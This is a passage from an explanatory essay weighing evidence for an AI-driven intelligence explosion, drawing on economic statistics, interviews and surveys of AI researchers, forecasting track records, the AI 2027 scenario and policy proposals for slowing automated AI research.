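Given those concessions, spectacular results in mathematics alone can't refute the thesis, but rapid adoption could. The comparison with electricity would fail if firms reorganised around AI within two or three years and hospitals and courts followed soon afterwards.

### A break that the statistics miss

Khanna (2026) interviewed the economist Michael Spence in *Now you see it, now you don’t*. Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. This could happen for ordinary reasons, even though it sounds like an excuse.

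National accounts record what people pay, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody would sell, would add nothing to GDP beyond the cost of finding it. Growth figures also give less weight to a service when people spend less on it. If AI makes a service ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much of it, their spending on it halves, and further improvements in that service count for less in total growth. Nordhaus found this pattern in data on 89 categories of American spending since 1929, but the effect was small, at around a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year.

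Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic also applies to whole economies. If AI did a tenth of the work instantly and at no cost, output would rise by only 11%. Earlier computing also improved much faster than the economy. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet overall productivity growth was slower after 1970 than before. Productivity figures therefore reflected almost none of the progress in computing.

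Supporters of the idea of a break can use these arguments to explain away any evidence against it, unless they say in advance what they expect to see. Delayed adoption is a good explanation while most firms hardly use AI, but it would stop being one if most firms had used AI for a large share of their work for five years and output per hour were still growing by about 2% a year. Mismeasurement should also have detectable effects. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians were missing large improvements in information technology, the industries that buy it should show unexplained gains, and up to 2014 they generally didn't.

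Some evidence against a qualitative break could come sooner. If AI companies have much better algorithms that they keep to themselves, their prices for a given level of performance should fall faster than before, and public records should eventually reflect the improvement. If the rate of solutions in mathematics fell back to a few famous problems a year by 2028, even with stronger models working on them, that would suggest a one-time gain. Automated laboratories should shrink the scientists' backlogs if a shortage of labor is holding science back. If the backlogs kept growing anyway, the more likely explanation would be that AI produces more hypotheses than are worth testing.

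## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most of those tests will take years, and governments and companies have to plan before the results are in, so many of them rely on expert opinion. Surveys can show how widely informed people disagree and what evidence would change their minds, but not who is right. This is especially true here because nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion, so nobody has a record of predicting one.

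### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 had written papers on the subject, eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. People who don't take the topic seriously presumably ignored the invitation, although the interviewers asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them.

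The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, what milestones would signal one, and what the risks were. They defined an explosion as AI systems developing better AI systems ever faster, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs people. This definition is stricter than the earlier one of closure, which allows some human involvement.

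Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. So at least 11 were both doubtful and worried, which is reasonable if they thought an explosion unlikely but very dangerous. A follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), adds that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI systems could match human AI researchers, while the other nine saw large obstacles.

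Those who saw a clear path usually began their argument with programming. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is already almost good enough at AI research. Once models can judge their own answers, the researcher argued, human time will stop limiting progress. Doubters mentioned shortages of computing power or data. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and choosing what to research, and many of them expected the choosing to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that it is hard to train a model to recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance because even experts can't do it.

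Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw obstacles. Participants suggested that this is because believers take jobs at AI companies, company staff see new models first, and companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Academics face pressures too, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The opinion of company staff should count for more if they are more confident because they see more, but not if the difference comes from hiring or incentives. Interviewing the same people before and after they joined a company would help separate these explanations.

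The interviews predate most of the evidence from 2026, so the milestones that participants named may now be more useful than their predictions. One suggested watching for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive, which is close to Cotra's guess about Anthropic. Another would take an explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating research ideas in unfamiliar fields. Most models did little better than guessing on TASTE, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

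### Surveys of published researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It is the newest large survey of its kind to ask about an intelligence explosion, but the researchers answered in October 2023, before reasoning models and useful coding agents.

Respondents to the 2023 survey read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years progress could become more than ten times as fast. The median respondent put the chance that the argument is "broadly correct" at 41–60%, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Only 299 people answered this question in 2023.

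Researchers' estimates varied widely around the median. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, half the researchers put the chance at 40% or less, 21% put it between 40% and 60%, and 29% put it above 60%.

On another question, the median researcher gave a much lower answer, a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who expects an explosion soon could also give a low answer, because AI might automate AI research long before it can do every job, including plumbing and nursing. Much of the explosion would then be over before the two years began.

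### What would change forecasters' minds

METR (2025) asked about a more precisely defined event in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in general forecasting. They estimated the chance that the effective computing power behind AI would grow three times as fast, increasing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

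The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which closed most of the gap. Supposing success at day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

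The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained when both groups were asked to suppose that AI progress had tripled in speed. Some of the disagreement was about what the question implied, because the experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean artificial general intelligence had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were divided about that. The superforecasters also expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

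With eighteen participants, one or two people could shift a median considerably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. METR later estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, but that is below the threefold threshold and based on a different measure.

### How accurate forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic. Todd says they were only a little too optimistic, but by his own account, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

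In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

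Forecasters who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. Their median prediction was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

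Half of these forecasters expected machines that could do every job by 2030. They predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later, so accuracy over one year isn't a good reason to trust either group's view of an intelligence explosion. A history of underestimating progress also doesn't mean that everyone should raise their odds of an explosion, because forecasters may only have underestimated what human researchers would achieve with more money and chips.

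In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misstated a survey result when it wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert could be sure that the scenario would not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it as the closest match. The institute corrected the wording after a critic noticed the error.

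### *AI 2027* so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates programming early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligent systems by the end of the year. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

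Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since checked the predictions against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the source of the first three rows below. The other rows compare the group's markers for 2026 with METR's assessment and with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Fortune reported in November as $17 billion.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
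| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | About $68 billion (Anthropic) |
| Speed-up of AI software research from AI, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, partly because of AI |

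In February, the group judged that its quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. Later in the year, it put the pace at 70–90%. At the 65% pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff.

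The group's forecast dates also moved later during 2025 and then earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The predictions in *AI 2027* have been accurate enough that it would be wrong to dismiss the scenario as fantasy. But most of those that can be checked so far, including revenue and programming ability, cover the period before any intelligence explosion, and people who expect no explosion could have predicted much of that too. The claims that set *AI 2027* apart concern what happens after AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project expected that the evidence at the end of 2026 would not settle whether this would begin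 in 2027.

### Preparing for an explosion

In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urged governments to prepare for the possibility that years of AI progress could happen in months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They think the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, and that AI's help with research has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

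They estimate what might happen if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. Using the average of earlier estimates for three fields, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

In the notation used earlier, they set λ at 1.4, although duplicated effort should keep it at or below 1. This choice matters little, since setting λ to 1 with the same return to research stretches the time to just under two years. Training time could matter much more, because the ninth doubling takes about two weeks in their calculation, while training a leading model takes about three months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how much training time would slow progress.

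They want companies to report standard measures of automated research, and governments to develop ways to slow that research and prepare plans for emergencies. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by holding back every company except a favoured one. Their case depends on how much is at stake as well as how likely an explosion is, so someone who thinks one unlikely could still support much of it.

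### Has it already begun?

Company leaders Altman and Musk go further and say the singularity has begun. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press article published in Fortune, reports that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. He said that attempts to have models improve new AI systems had so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Under the looser definition, he and the company leaders could agree that recursive self-improvement has begun and still expect very different futures.

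In a more cautious statement in July, company employees asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but also that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder notes that it doesn't call for a pause and that the signatories disagree with one another. An early copy of the list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic, so the signatures are a poor guide to opinion across the industry.

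Predicting that AI will automate the work is also different from predicting an intelligence explosion. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) list four conditions that would have to hold for recursive self-improvement to be near. AI would have to keep getting better at writing code, move on to open-ended tasks, take over more of engineers' work with no loss of quality, and outdo the best human programmers in the judgement of both company researchers and outsiders. All four could hold even if each further improvement still took more effort than AI could supply.

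People who expect fast progress without an explosion emphasise that possibility, or the slow spread of technology. Naam thinks the loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. Other doubters have tested the agents directly. R&D World reports that in the experiment with unpublished conference submissions mentioned earlier, each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and extra computing power. The researchers who graded the work recommended rejection, but they knew that AI had done it, and the original studies had taken far longer and used much more computing power. Some of the experimenters had already said publicly that they doubted an explosion was imminent.

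Both sides have something to gain from being believed. Axios reports that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and investors would be unlikely to fund that if they thought it impossible. Researchers who study the dangers need funders to take them seriously, and academics who have publicly predicted slower change have reputations to protect. These interests are a reason to check claims against other evidence, but they aren't a measure of how wrong anyone is. Company leaders probably had the strongest financial motive to exaggerate, but in Todd's comparison their forecasts were more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had much less at stake.
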